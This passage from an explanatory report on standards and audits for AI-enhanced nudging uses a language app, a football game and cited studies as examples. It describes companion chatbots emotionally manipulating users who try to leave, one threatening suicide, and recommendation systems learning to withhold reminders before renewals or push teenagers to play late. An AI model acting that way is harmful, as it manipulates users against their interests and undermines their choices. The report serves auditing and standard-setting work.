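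The loss of the audit methods matters more. The first scope included methods for companies to assess themselves and for outsiders to check them. Without these, an auditor can still test a company against requirements, but has to decide how many users to sample, how long to follow them and what counts as a failure. When an app personalises its sequence of messages, these choices could determine the result. One auditor might approve the app after reading the forty messages in its library, while another might reject it after following a hundred shoppers for a month.

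The new wording on processes and indicators is also less tailored to individual industries. Under the proposal, the clothes company could have expected guidance and indicators for retail. The standard now seems, from its abstract, to offer general processes for everyone, with examples from particular fields. This is closer to the division of labour that Bisconti and Galisai recommend, but it only works if somebody writes the sector-specific standards.

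A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. By excluding such systems, the proposers evidently meant to exclude ordinary software without AI, because they explained the phrase that way in brackets. But a trained model can also be deterministic, and a company might have argued that its recommendation system was exempt because it always sent the same message to the same type of customer. Removing the exclusion prevents that argument, but it also removes the distinction the proposers drew about responsibility. When people design a nudge for a deterministic system, it is clear who is morally responsible for it. When a learning system puts together a sequence of nudges, nobody chose the sequence, and the proposers saw this as the problem that needed a standard.

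The full text could restore anything that ISO's abstract leaves out, including the audit methods and the exclusion. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging*, the UK page for comments on the draft, gives a third version of the scope. It adds "methodology" to the list of contents and describes the document as a support for bodies that protect individuals, "including consumers and workers". That was part of the purpose in the 2022 proposal, but ISO's abstract omits it. The abstract alone is therefore not a good reason for an implementer to drop plans for an outside audit or for consulting workers.

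### What the draft contains

The table of contents is public in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), part of a bilingual German and English edition. The headings below are translated from the German, and the English draft may word them differently. The German headings use three different expressions for "AI-enhanced" (*KI-gestützt*, *KI-verstärkt* and *durch KI verbessert*). The English wording is the safer guide because English is the original language of the DIS.

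After the scope and references, clause 3 defines terms in four groups: general and decision-related concepts, ethical concepts, risk and quality, and vulnerability. The separate group for vulnerability fits the drafters' stated concern for children and other protected groups. Clause 4 lists three abbreviations: AI, XAI (explainable AI) and CRIA. The last usually stands for child rights impact assessment, which also fits that concern.

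Clause 5 is about six pages long and covers the concept of AI-enhanced nudging, its types, a methodology and a strategy for dealing with it. One heading describes such nudging as "informational disruption mechanisms", an unusual phrase that the contents list does not explain. The headings also do not show whether the types are the same four as in the audit framework.

Clause 6, the longest at about seventeen pages, contains the procedures and criteria. These run from a description of the AI system through an ethics risk assessment to monitoring and mitigation. A table gives examples of positive and negative AI-enhanced nudges. The headings alone don't show how much of the procedure is compulsory.

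Two annexes follow, one with useful guides and one with use cases. Both are informative, so they add no requirements. The use cases fill about thirteen pages, a quarter of the document. Their illustrations include screens for managing a subscription, giving to charity, setting privacy preferences, finding contacts when joining a service and deleting an account. Others show product suggestions, coupons, delivery costs and prices that depend on the customer's device.

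The last three don't fit the usual definition of a nudge well. A nudge should barely change incentives, but a coupon or a higher price for owners of a certain phone does change them. The drafters may be using a broader definition, as P7008's drafters did in 2017, or may have included these cases to show the limits of the term. A company that sets prices with AI should check the definitions in clause 3 before deciding that the draft doesn't apply to it.

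Most of the illustrations show ordinary shopping and account screens. No caption mentions a chatbot, although Devillers's example with Deutsche Telekom could appear in the text without a picture. No heading or caption mentions a sequence of nudges. The clauses themselves may still cover sequences, which readers can check by buying the draft from DIN, from €76.70.

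## Deciding whether a system is covered, and finding its nudges

The ISO/IEC draft's procedures are in a sensible order, because a company has to find a nudge before it can judge the harm in it. According to DIN's contents list, they start with a description of the AI system, its scope and its goals, and cover nudge detection and choice architecture well before the ethics risk assessment. The headings don't show how to carry out these steps. The questions in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* give more practical detail, and many of them suit apps for adults just as well.

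### Describing the system

The owner of a language-learning app with a monthly subscription could accurately describe it as an app that teaches languages and uses machine learning to choose the lessons, but that description wouldn't help anyone find the app's nudges.

A more useful description starts with the goals, and there is usually more than one. The company may say it wants people to learn Spanish, while its engineers train the software to increase renewals. Any nudge the software develops on its own will serve renewals, so the description needs to include both goals.

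It also needs to cover everyone and everything that acts on the learner. The audit framework has questions about whether the agent is a person, a machine or a mixture, and about how many agents can act on the same person at once. In this app, one team's model times the reminders, another's picks offers for people who try to cancel, and a third team runs a chatbot tutor. Each team could describe its own part correctly without anyone noticing that all three contact the same learner on the same evening. The app may also affect people who never open it, such as a parent who pays for a teenager's subscription.

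The framework separates personal data, which identify someone, from biometric data and from proxy data, which a company infers from other data. The language app, for example, scores how likely each learner is to cancel. Learners didn't supply that score and can't see it, so a description that lists only what they typed in would leave it out.

Finally, the staff need to agree on what a nudge is. Marketing people may count a coupon as a nudge, while engineers may not count the order of the lessons as one. Under the framework, the company should put its definition in a public document. An outsider could then check whether the inventory follows it.

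### From a cookie banner to a fitness watch

A company that has not yet read the definitions in the drafts can use the public descriptions to decide provisionally whether its system is covered. ISO's abstract limits ISO/IEC 25029 to AI-enhanced digital nudges. IEEE's current page for P7008, *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, is about systems that influence behaviour adaptively and by subtle means.

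A cookie banner that shows every visitor the same large "Accept all" button and a small link to the other settings is a nudge, and possibly a dark pattern, but it falls outside ISO/IEC 25029 because people designed it and no AI system is involved. The original European proposal, on BSI's page, expressly excluded nudges of this kind. IEEE SA's 2017 definition of a nudge doesn't require adaptation, but it covers only nudges from robotic, intelligent or autonomous systems, and an ordinary website isn't one. Data protection rules apply to the banner whether or not these standards cover it.

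Whether a consent banner is covered can depend on how its design was chosen. A site might use a learning system to test two hundred versions on its visitors and pick the one that gets the most consent, then switch the system off and show everyone that version. If an AI-enhanced nudge is one that an AI system selects, this banner qualifies, even though it now looks and behaves just like one that a designer drew. An auditor therefore has to find out how the company arrived at a design as well as what the design does today.

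A recommendation feed that learns from each user is a much clearer case. The audit framework lists recommendation systems and the order of posts in a feed as examples of AI nudges on social media, and two illustrations in the ISO/IEC draft's annex show product suggestions. Such a feed also fits P7008's description because it adapts and few people notice its ordering.

Every list needs an order, so if ranking alone is enough to make a nudge, a search engine nudges people each time it answers a query. The purpose of the ranking partly separates the cases. Ranking results by how well they match a query helps people find what they asked for, whereas ranking posts by expected viewing time has a target behaviour, which is to keep watching. Many feeds combine the two, and a company that isn't sure about its own would be safer including it.

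A fitness watch that buzzes after every fifty minutes of sitting follows a fixed rule. If the watch learns when its owner tends to respond and times its reminders to match, the reminders become AI-enhanced nudges. The owner may welcome them, but the ISO/IEC draft seems to cover nudges with a good purpose too, since it has a table of positive as well as negative examples.

Whether P7008 covers the watch is slightly less certain. In its call for members, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society described systems that may learn from how well their nudges work, as the watch does. But the manufacturer could argue that a buzz on the wrist isn't a "subtle" means of influence. Although the buzz is obvious, its timing is subtle, because the owner probably won't notice that the reminder came when she was least likely to ignore it.

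### A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of their makers earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye.

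The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders judged 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the technology doesn't make such replies inevitable. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion wrote as though the user couldn't leave without its permission.

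These replies keep people talking. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also worked, though less well. A button for ending the conversation was on the screen throughout. In a sample of the chats that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not.

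By the classic definition, such a reply looks like a nudge, because it predictably changes behaviour, the user can still leave, and no money is involved. De Freitas and colleagues contrast these tactics with ordinary nudges because they come after the user has announced a decision and play on emotions to override it. That difference justifies judging them more harshly, but it is a weak reason to leave them out of a standard on nudging. P7008's 2017 definition fits them well because it includes manipulation and effects on emotions. The 2026 wording fits less well because it describes nudges as subtle, and a companion that pretends to grab the user's arm is not. Still, excluding a tactic for being too blatant would be odd, and companies should not rely on that reading.

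The source of the replies is harder to identify. The company may have instructed the model to delay goodbyes, training for engagement may have produced the habit, or the character's creator may have written a clingy personality. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. An audit of replies can't distinguish between these explanations. The source doesn't affect coverage under a definition based on effects, but it could under P7008's 2017 wording, which covers only designed influence.

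Goodbyes are only one of the moments to examine. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. Companions coaxed them to continue, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common these behaviours are, and it recruited people partly through online forums, but it gives an auditor more triggers to look for.

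None of these tactics needs a button or a pop-up, so *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) separates dark patterns in conversation from those in interfaces. A company that checks its app screen by screen would record one chat window and miss the tactics used in the conversation.

### Prices, coupons and delivery costs

The ISO/IEC draft's illustrations of coupons, device-based prices and delivery costs are harder to classify, because a different price normally changes the incentives. DIN's list still captions all three as nudges.

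Whether the illustrations count as nudges depends partly on what they show. If a travel site lists higher-priced hotels first for people with expensive phones, it changes the order but not the prices, so this is a nudge on any definition. If it charges them more for the same room, it changes the incentive. The same distinction applies to delivery costs. A message that the customer is €4 short of free delivery draws attention to an existing rule, while a higher delivery fee is a higher price. For either example to count as AI-enhanced, an AI system must also be involved, so a fixed surcharge that a manager set for one brand of phone would not qualify.

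The best argument for including prices is that the same software often chooses between a price and a nudge. When a learner tries to cancel, the language app can offer a pause, a message from the tutor or a coupon, and it picks whichever is most likely to keep that person paying. An inventory without the coupon would describe only part of the system. A company could also take a nudge outside the standard by adding a small discount. And people will disagree about what counts as a significant incentive, because one euro would sway some customers and not others.

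On the other side, prices raise different ethical problems from nudges. The main complaint about device-based prices is that they treat customers unequally, whereas the complaint about nudges is that they interfere with choice. Disclosure also helps less with prices. Someone who learns that a low-stock notice is a nudge can give it less weight, but someone who learns that she is being charged more because of her phone must still pay up or shop elsewhere. Defenders of nudging also rely on the claim that nudges leave incentives alone, which isn't true of a surcharge. If every discount counted as a nudge, a shop that used AI to plan its sales would have to put each one through an ethics procedure.

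The audit framework defines nudges more broadly, as mechanisms that intervene in an exchange of information to influence how the recipient decides. It sets no conditions about incentives or open options. The definition is meant to be morally neutral, so it covers both helpful reminders and dark patterns. Panai, the European draft's editor, co-wrote the framework, which may explain why the annex uses "nudge" so broadly.

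It is better to use the wide meaning of "nudge" when finding nudges and the narrow one when judging them. A company can list every coupon and personalized price, mark the entries that change what someone pays, and assess those for fairness between customers as well as for their effect on choice. A narrower definition in the final standard would then make little difference.

### An inventory for the language app

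Several of the framework's questions concern the nudges themselves. They cover whether the company has a catalogue of the nudges its designers made, whether an AI system creates new ones for each user or decides their order, and whether anyone has looked for unintended ones. An inventory for the language app could look like this:

| Nudge | Trigger | Target behaviour | Who or what selects it | Data used |
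|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual plan preselected | Learner opens the payment page | Choose the annual plan | Designers | None |
| Warning about losing a streak | No lesson by 8 p.m. | Do a lesson today | Designers, by a fixed rule | Length of streak |
| Practice reminder | Model predicts a good moment | Open the app | AI system, from twelve messages by staff | Past responses, time of day |
| Order of lessons | Learner opens the app | Start another lesson | AI system | Lesson history, time spent |
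| Pause, tutor's message or coupon (changes price) | Learner taps "Cancel" | Keep the subscription | AI system, from three offers by staff | Predicted chance of cancelling |
| Tutor's reply to a goodbye | Learner types that they are leaving | Keep chatting | Language model | The conversation |
| Easier lessons before renewal | Payment due within a week | Renew | AI system | Renewal date, error rate |
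| No reminders before renewal | Payment due within a week, learner inactive | Renew without thinking about it | AI system | Renewal date, days since last lesson |

The designers could fill in the first five rows from their own files. The tutor's reply takes more work because nobody wrote it, but the company can list it as a type of reply and attach examples from real conversations. Nobody can list every lesson order that every learner has seen, so the inventory should instead record what the system can vary and what it optimises for.

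The last two rows would be missing from the designers' list because nobody at the company decided to make lessons easier before a payment. The system detected that learners who had just done well were more likely to renew, and it controlled the lessons. The timing of the easy week depends on the billing date, even though a teacher might see nothing wrong with an easy week in itself.

The missing reminders are even easier to overlook, because a catalogue of messages includes only those the app sent. Someone who hasn't opened the app for a month may see a reminder, realise that she is still paying and cancel. A system that optimises for renewals can learn to send her no reminders until the payment has gone through. The company may not owe anyone a reminder, but the app sends them to inactive learners at other times of the month and withholds them just when they would prompt a decision about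 money.

An auditor can begin looking for nudges like these by using the system's logs to see how the things it controls vary. For example, the auditor might find that inactive learners receive a reminder on 60% of days for most of the month, but on only 5% of days in the week before a payment. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a rule that sends fewer reminders to people who keep ignoring them. Comparing learners who have been inactive for the same length of time but have different payment dates would help to rule that out. This comparison requires logs that include the occasions when the system could have sent a reminder but didn't.

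In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used logs in a similar way to study three chatbots. They sorted about 47,000 turns of conversation, with five categories for users' messages, such as distress and requests for help, and seven for the chatbots' replies. They then estimated how likely each type of reply was to follow each type of message. In a group of 110 people who chatted weekly with GPT-4.1 for four weeks, the chatbot gradually asked fewer follow-up questions when users were distressed, a change that could be seen only by comparing many replies.

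Most of those replies weren't nudges in any useful sense, but the method would suit an inventory of nudges. However, the AI model that labelled the conversations found only about three in ten of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred someone elsewhere. A company that relied on such labels would need people to check a sample, or it could miss whole types of nudge.

To find out whether an AI system creates or orders nudges, the framework directs auditors to the product's code, design and functions, because documents won't be enough. It accepts an internal assessment for unintended nudges, which it suggests can arise when several intended ones combine. It also calls for training so that developers can recognise nudges, but its evidence for this is an employee handbook, which can't show that the training worked. An auditor might learn more by asking whether the company measures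 how well its nudges perform, which is another of the framework's questions. If a dashboard tracks how many people stay after seeing a particular screen, somebody already thinks of that screen as a way to influence users.

Once the list is complete, the company can look at how the nudges are arranged around each decision. The ISO/IEC draft's section on choice architecture includes an illustration of different perspectives on the same architecture. In the language app, the designer of the cancellation page may see the offer of a pause as a helpful alternative, while a learner who has already decided to cancel sees it as the third screen she has to get through before she can leave. The company can compare the two views by counting the taps needed to stay and to leave. If staying takes one tap and leaving takes seven, the company will struggle to argue that its nudges are easy to avoid.

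### What IEEE 7014.1 and P7027 add

Some kinds of influence don't fit into an inventory, because they don't steer people towards any particular choice. A chatbot may tell a lonely user every day that it understands her, and after six months she may depend on it, yet there is no obvious trigger or target behaviour to record. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that companions may gain influence over people's behaviour by adjusting to their personalities and tastes. It also warns that there has been little systematic research on the harm companions may do.

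IEEE 7014.1-2026 deals with this kind of relationship. IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) applies it to general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, assistants, agents or similar partners. Unlike the two nudging drafts, the standard is finished, and Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* describes it as free to read. Some of its 29 recommendations address manipulation and nudging, so it overlaps with P7008 and ISO/IEC 25029. It also covers emotional dependency, flattery, sexual interaction, mental health crises and chatbots that imitate the dead, none of which appears in the public descriptions of the nudging drafts.

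The central distinction is between weak and strong empathy. McStay (2026) explains in *Intimate Functionality* that a system with weak empathy detects and responds to someone's emotional state without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling and a sense of responsibility. Blurring the two causes harm by leading people to believe the system cares about them. The remedies include explaining the distinction to new users, repeating the explanation in long sessions, watching for early signs of dependency and directing distressed users to human help. McStay chaired the working group, so his praise for the standard isn't independent, but he concedes that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it.

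Companies that don't make specialised companion apps may also need this standard. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, and 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they used. If learners start confiding in the language app's tutor, the company will have problems similar to those of a companion app maker. The nudge inventory and the IEEE 7014.1 recommendations then work best together. The inventory would include the tutor's reply to a goodbye, and the recommendations would prompt the company to look at how attached the learner had become before she tried to leave.

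P7027 is at a much earlier stage. The IEEE approved the project on 4 June 2026. According to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, it covers robots with a physical body that interact with people repeatedly in homes, schools, care and similar settings. The risks include attachment, confusion between a robot and a human carer, the loss of human relationships, and influence on behaviour. The robot in P7008's example that talks to students about careers would probably come under P7027 if it met them regularly. The police robot in the park would not, because the scope excludes law enforcement.

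It is unclear whether companion apps without a body are covered. The scope requires physical embodiment, which appears to rule them out, but the list of exclusions mentions only software agents "without sustained social interaction capabilities", and companion apps clearly have those. The working group may resolve this as it writes the draft. Until then, IEEE 7014.1 is the better guide for a chatbot on a phone.

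## Assessing the ethical risk: neutrality as the target

An inventory of nudges shows how an app influences people, and in the ethics risk assessment an organisation judges what harm those nudges may do and whether that harm is acceptable. According to DIN's contents list, the ISO/IEC draft precedes this assessment with multidisciplinary risk identification, an analysis of "information dimensions" and an ethical foresight analysis. The assessment includes a threshold of ethical neutrality and ends in a declaration of neutrality. The German word for "declaration", *Erklärung*, can also mean "explanation", so the English text may require less of a company than this translation suggests.

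The public list doesn't show how the threshold is set, or whether a bank and a children's game have to meet the same one. The section on the threshold fits on one page with a diagram. That is enough space for a strict rule, but it leaves little room for separate limits for different products or groups of users.

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, by Panai and the philosopher Marianna Ganapini, is the best public guide to what "neutrality" could mean in the ISO/IEC text. It describes neutrality as the state a company should preserve when it uses nudges, so that the nudges add no moral harm. The standard may define it differently.

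### Judging the whole situation

Many AI audits follow a system through its life cycle, from design to release. Ganapini and Panai think this approach overlooks the setting in which harm occurs. For example, a reward in a video game may be harmless on a Saturday afternoon but do a good deal of harm at one in the morning on a school night, and a review of the code would not reveal the difference.

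They therefore model the whole situation, using a scheme from Floridi's work on information ethics. It has three main parts. The agent is whatever acts, which in a game is usually a cluster of systems that the assessor treats as one. The receiver is the person or group the agent acts on. An information process, such as a message or an offer, connects the two, and nudges occur within it.

The agent and the receiver each have what the framework calls a shell, a partial picture of the world. A boy playing an online football game may not know that the game has just picked him an easy opponent. The game may have recorded his age as 19 because he lied when he signed up. An assessor who compares the two pictures can see where a nudge depends on something missing from one of them.

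The scheme also changes what the assessor has to prove. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) says that an ethical inquiry can focus on the agent, the action or those affected by it. He argues that focusing on those affected makes sense when many people and programs contribute to a result that none of them intended. Under this approach, the assessor has to show that the football game contributed to teenagers losing sleep, but not that its makers wanted this to happen.

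### Risk factors, and why children come first

Ganapini and Panai define an ethical risk as any situation likely to lead away from an intended ethical goal, which in their case is neutrality. In a June 2023 summary of *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini gives a more familiar definition of risk as the probability of causing harm. Harm here means the violation of key interests and rights, an idea Ganapini bases on the work of John Stuart Mill.

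The summary's version is easier to apply because an assessor can ask which interest is at stake, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. With the original definition, the assessor has to know what counts as neutral before they can recognise a departure from it.

On either definition, nudges mostly do harm by making other risks worse. The framework lists five risk factors for social media. Systems that learn from data are harder to predict than systems that follow rules. Open environments, where strangers can post and send messages, are hard to control. Problems take a long time to detect because staff need a lot of data to know what is normal, and there may be no normal if every user has a different experience. Finally, some users have trouble understanding what they see, and some have trouble resisting it.

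Children are more likely to have trouble with both. According to the framework, adults can often overcome a nudge if they want to, but children and adolescents hardly ever can. This is a strong claim, and the two papers cited for it are about adolescent judgement in general, so a difference is plausible but its size is uncertain. The framework also argues that children may not yet have settled values to refer back to. An adult who stays up gaming, by contrast, can at least compare the evening with the one he had planned.

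Besides age, the framework mentions disability, language and culture as sources of vulnerability, and it recommends that companies find out during registration whether a user belongs to a protected group. It notes that this means collecting more personal data, and calls for an ethics committee and strict controls on who holds the information. Data on which players have poor impulse control could help a game company protect them, but the game's learning system could use the same data to sell them things.

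### More than ninety questions

The framework has four groups of criteria. Oversight criteria cover how the company governs itself, including its ethics committee, its records and its compliance with the law. Agent-related criteria cover the systems that act on users, and receiver-related criteria cover the users themselves. Criteria for the information process cover the nudges and the messages that carry them.

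These criteria contain more than ninety questions, nearly all paired with a type of evidence. Questions about the nudging systems start only after about the first third, which mostly concerns committees, ethical codes, diversity and staff training. Some of these early questions are shrewd. For example, an auditor should find out when the company adopted its ethical code, because a code that appeared suddenly after a scandal may be for show. Parents, teachers and children should also have seats on the ethics committee, partly so that experts don't decide everything for them.

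Fewer than a quarter of the questions call for a physical test of the product, and most of the rest rely on documents. The type of evidence doesn't always suit the question. For example, the framework calls for a physical test of whether a game's nudges serve a child's best interests. An hour with the game could confirm that it has a pause button, but not how two years of playing affects a child's schoolwork. The framework deals with this better elsewhere by recommending that companies work with an independent centre that studies medium- and long-term effects.

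### A football game at eleven at night

Suppose a studio runs a free football game for phones that is popular with 13- to 17-year-olds. A learning system chooses prompts to increase the time people spend playing. When a player seems about to stop, the game offers a bonus that expires in ten minutes. After three defeats in a row, it finds a weaker opponent. It also tells players when their teammates are online. Nobody told the system to take the time of day into account, but it has learned that the bonus works best after 11 p.m.

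The assessment starts with the harm these prompts might do. The framework calls for specialists here, such as developmental psychologists, whose CVs auditors should check. The specialists would probably begin with lost sleep. The framework divides dark patterns in games into those that take up time, cost money or use social ties. The football game's bonus and teammate alerts match the first and last types. If the game sells boots or player cards, they would look at spending too. The framework mentions a 19-year-old who spent more than $17,000 on in-game purchases, but this extreme case doesn't show how often such losses happen.

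Foresight means considering longer-term effects. One of the framework's questions is whether long exposure to nudges could weaken a child's ability to make decisions or to understand messages on a screen. The studio can't answer this from a month of data, but it can list the signs it would expect if the answer were yes, such as players who gradually stop turning down the bonus.

An auditor who checked the studio's assessment could request the following evidence, most of which comes from the framework's list:

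| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who approved the expiring bonus, and how did they weigh players' interests against shareholders'? | The ethics committee's register of decisions, with written reasons |
| Did anyone with knowledge of adolescents review the prompts? | Contracts and CVs of the experts |
| Does an AI system choose the order and timing? | Code, design documents and the goal the system optimises for |
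| Do the prompts keep people playing beyond the studio's own risk limits? | Code, and session logs from before and after each prompt |
| Would staff notice a player who was coming to harm? | Procedures for monitoring under-18s, subgroups and extreme cases, and how often staff run them |
| Can a 13-year-old pass as an adult? | A test of the age check |
| Can players stop without losing progress? | A test of the pause and save functions |

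Suppose the studio produces everything. The register shows that the committee discussed the bonus and approved it because the average evening session grew only from 50 to 54 minutes. The experts are well qualified and the pause button works. But the logs show that the keenest players under 16 now play past midnight on four school nights a week, up from two.

The framework has no pass mark, so it can't show whether the studio has preserved ethical neutrality. Ganapini and Panai acknowledge that they provide neither definitive answers to their criteria nor a way to rate companies' levels of risk, and that the audit still needs testing. One especially awkward gap is that the question about keeping people playing too long depends on limits the studio has set for itself, so it can't detect the problem in a studio that has set none.

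The auditor could still criticise the committee for relying on an average. The framework's questions about subgroups and extreme cases exist for this purpose. But even if the committee overlooked these players, the auditor can't conclude that the game is not neutral without knowing what neutrality requires.

### The case for neutrality

The framework doesn't set out its argument for neutrality as a list, and it leaves the claim about agreement implicit, but the reasoning seems to be as follows:

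1. A nudge has no moral value in itself. Its value depends on the people and systems involved and on the setting.
2. AI systems can produce nudges that nobody intended, so an assessor should look at what happens to the receiver.
3. Companies and countries hold different ethical views, and an audit built on one theory would be of little use to people who reject it.
4. Whatever their theory, they can agree that nudges shouldn't leave people morally worse off.
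5. An audit should therefore aim for a state in which nudges add no moral harm.

The setting of a nudge clearly matters. A warning about a broken streak can help one person finish a language course and keep another at a slot machine. But the nudge itself seems to matter too. A shop that says it has one coat left when it has fifty is lying, even if the shopper loves the coat.

Judging by results also excuses some careless companies. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) discusses a driver who speeds on a motorway but causes no accident, only because the rest of the system absorbs the danger. Floridi thinks it irresponsible to rely on that. The football studio would be in a similar position if most parents took their children's phones away at ten. Its results would look neutral because of the parents, and parents in the next country where it launched the game might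 have different habits.

Even an audit that doesn't depend on any ethical theory needs somebody to decide what counts as harm. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi explains his approach with an imaginary machine with four states. He stipulates that one is bad, two are neutral and one is good, and says that he is assuming a theory of value that can sort them. An assessor can't make that assumption. Two members of the studio's committee may agree that nudges should add no moral harm, but one may think that an evening of online football with school friends is good for a lonely boy, while the other thinks it a waste of his time.

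### Compared with what?

"Adds no harm" also implies a comparison, and a studio that chooses the baseline can often determine the result. Some teenagers lose sleep over the current version who wouldn't if the game had no bonus. But the current version may be an improvement on last year's, which sent alerts all night, and it may be about the same as a rival's game.

The screen after each match, like the canteen's counter, has to be arranged somehow, which complicates the obvious baseline of the game as it would be if nobody had tried to influence the players. Sunstein (2015) concludes in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that people can reasonably object to particular nudges but not to choice architecture as such.

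Critics of nudging see a moral difference between an environment that happens to affect people and one that somebody arranged to affect them, because only the second makes people's choices depend on another person's will. If they're right, a version of the game that nobody designed to influence players would be a fair baseline after all.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, think the difference between intervening and doing nothing largely disappears once the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of every option. In their example, Carolyn manages a cafeteria and knows what customers will choose under each layout, including the one she would get by doing nothing. Customers force her out, and her replacements, who don't know how layouts affect choices, happen to put up nearly the same one. James, who is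 as expert as Carolyn, then takes over and leaves it alone because he likes its effects. Ivanković and Moles argue that a customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. They contrast both with Bill, a novice who understands only one trick and could refrain from using it.

A studio that tests every version of its game on thousands of players is much more like Carolyn than Bill. It knows how long people play with the bonus and without it, so it can't call either version untouched. But Ivanković and Moles don't say which version it should choose. Their argument shows only that an option isn't better for having been left unmodified, and is compatible with layouts that serve health, profit or anything else.

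The argument could also give companies a reason to stay ignorant. If a company's control over its users depends on what it can predict, a studio might stop measuring late-night play and claim to be as innocent as Bill. A standard can prevent this by requiring companies to monitor the effects of their nudges. This is one reason to treat assessment and monitoring as parts of the same job.

### The trouble with good nudges

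Neutrality is also a problem as a target when a nudge does good. Suppose the studio replaces the late bonus with a prompt that reads "Good place to stop?" and saves the player's progress, and teenagers sleep twenty minutes longer as a result. The prompt makes them better off, so it isn't neutral. Read literally, the framework's definition makes this prompt an ethical risk, because it covers anything likely to lead away from neutrality.

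Ganapini and Panai clearly don't want this. They recommend reinforcing unintended good effects and suggest positive nudges as a remedy for bad ones. In one place they describe the goal as "moral neutrality or goodness". Their first criterion is that children's best interests should be fundamental to a company's decisions, which requires much more than leaving children no worse off.

Their wording may come from "moral inertia", a phrase they share with Floridi. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* defines it as the tendency of most actions to stay neutral because their effects are too small to matter. The framework's goal is to preserve this inertia, but Floridi wants to weaken it because it also stops small good actions from making any difference. He would keep potentially harmful actions below the level at which they matter and help potentially good ones rise above it. He would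 encourage nudges like the bedtime prompt.

Sunstein (2026), in *Ethical Nudging*, goes further and argues that concern for welfare often makes nudging a duty. If the studio knows that a small prompt would help thousands of teenagers sleep, it also needs to justify leaving the prompt out, but auditors who aimed only at neutrality would never ask it to.

### How to defend neutrality

These objections are less damaging if neutrality is a minimum. A company would then have to show that its nudges don't make people worse off, but there would be no limit on how much the nudges could benefit them. This reading fits the framework's recommendations better than its definition of risk does, and the ISO/IEC committee could adopt it by adding a sentence to the draft, if the draft doesn't already say this.

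An action can also be neutral while having some effect. For Floridi, an action is neutral if it has no moral charge or if its charge is below a threshold of relevance. This definition answers the objection that no choice architecture is neutral. Every screen has some influence, but few people would call the position of the volume control a moral issue. The threshold also fits the original European proposal on BSI's page, which mentioned an "acceptable residual risk". "Ethically neutral" may mean much the same as "acceptably risky". If so, the second phrase would be less misleading, since parents who read that a game is ethically neutral may think it is harmless.

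A standard would need to set a threshold, though, and Floridi's work doesn't provide one. In his 2012 paper, Floridi calls finding the right level a serious difficulty and leaves it open because his argument doesn't depend on it. Four extra minutes an evening might be below any sensible threshold, and two extra late nights a week for a 14-year-old above it, but somebody would have to decide that and be able to defend it. They would also have to decide whether the threshold applied to each nudge or to all of them together, since many negligible nudges can add up to a harm.

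Floridi also counts actions as neutral when they offset each other, which companies could exploit. The studio might add a "take a break" message at nine o'clock and claim that it cancels out the bonus at eleven. It might also claim that one player's better sleep offsets another's worse sleep. An assessor should accept the first claim only if the same players stop earlier, and should reject the second because the boy who is tired at school gains nothing from the other player's rest.

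The best defence of neutrality is that companies with different ethical views can go through the same audit. Under the framework, an auditor checks that the company has recorded and justified its ethical decisions, and judges the quality of the justification "not ethically but procedurally". A studio in Seoul and one in Stockholm might disagree about how much independence a 15-year-old should have, but each would still have to identify who might suffer, consult people who know about children, give its reasons and keep them on file. Companies would have little reason to take part in an audit based on an ethical theory that half of them rejected.

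This is a good argument for a common procedure, but a weaker one for letting a company declare its product neutral at the end. Two studios, like the two police forces with the robot dog, could reach opposite conclusions and both declare neutrality. Readers would learn much more from a declaration that had to include the baseline, the harms the company counted, the groups it examined separately and the threshold it used. The football studio would then have to write that it compared this year's game with last year's and treated two extra late nights a week as negligible, which might make it reconsider signing the declaration.

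### Welfare, autonomy and rights as targets

A standard could aim for something more definite than neutrality. Sunstein's main test is welfare, and he treats people's own judgements as a good though imperfect guide to it. Under this test, the studio would ask whether players are better off by their own judgement. But it is unclear whether to use their judgement from before the nudge or after it, a difficulty Sunstein (2024) raises. At eight in the evening, a player might say she wants to be in bed by eleven. At midnight she is enjoying herself, and at seven the next morning she regrets staying up. After a year of nudges she may have come to like playing until two, in which case the game has partly caused her approval.

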